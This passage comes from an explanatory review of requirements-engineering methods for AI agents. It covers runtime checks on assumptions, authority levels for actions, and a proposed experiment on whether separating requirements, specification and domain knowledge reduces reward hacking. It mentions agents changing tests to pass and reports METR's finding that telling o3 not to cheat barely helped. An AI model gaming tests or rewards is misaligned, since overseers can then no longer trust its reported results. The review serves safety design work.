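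The check is the most useful part because it exposes an assumption that developers easily overlook. An agent that calls a booking service and receives no error may conclude that the user has a seat. Park's agent instead waits for the ticket to arrive by email. In the other example, an agent that stops a dangerous motor has to confirm from a sensor that the motor's speed is zero. These checks run every time the agent works, so they can detect an assumption that has become false since the developers wrote it down.

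The travel assistant also asks the user to approve the itinerary. This is sensible, but it relies on users approving only good itineraries, much as GPT-4o's training relied on users giving a thumbs-up only to helpful answers. Since the agent stores approved trips and imitates them, a user who approves a bad itinerary without reading it could cause the agent to repeat its mistakes, even though nobody retrains the model.

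Park's labels also differ from Jackson's. The job description lists manuals and company rules under the specification, and checking procedures under domain knowledge. In Jackson's terms, a fact about hotel prices belongs in D, while "wait for the ticket before reporting success" belongs in S because it is an instruction to the machine. Developers who used the form as printed might look for a false assumption in the wrong place.

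The only evidence for the method is the two examples, worked out on paper. Park writes that a formula "proves" that the agent's specification and knowledge converge on the requirement, but the formula is a statement of this claim, not a proof. Park asks for partners to test the method in real settings.

In *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary*, Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma (2026) object that Park's framework has no levels of authority and no rules about what an agent may remember. They sort actions into those an agent may take alone, those it may only propose, and those it may never take. Their hospital agent may read a patient's chart, must show draft discharge instructions to a clinician, and may never sign a discharge order. They also want developers to specify when an agent must stop, because "keep trying" is itself a decision about requirements.

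For a programming agent, the list of forbidden actions would obviously include changing the tests. Putting this rule in the prompt may not be enough, since METR found a task on which telling o3 not to cheat made almost no difference. Developers would do better to deny the agent permission to edit the test files. Arora and colleagues hope to translate such policies into tool restrictions and monitors automatically, but so far they have only illustrated the policy with two examples, after consulting two practitioners.

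None of these proposals includes a test of whether writing down R, S and D separately reduces reward hacking. The experiments on robust training measure reward hacking, but they compare training methods, not ways of designing a reward. A direct test would be fairly easy to run in simulated worlds with a hidden true reward. Two groups of engineers could write reward functions for the same tasks, with only one group listing the requirement and the domain assumptions first. The same algorithm could then train on both sets of reward functions. Both groups should get the same amount of time, because extra time to think about the reward might help even without the list.
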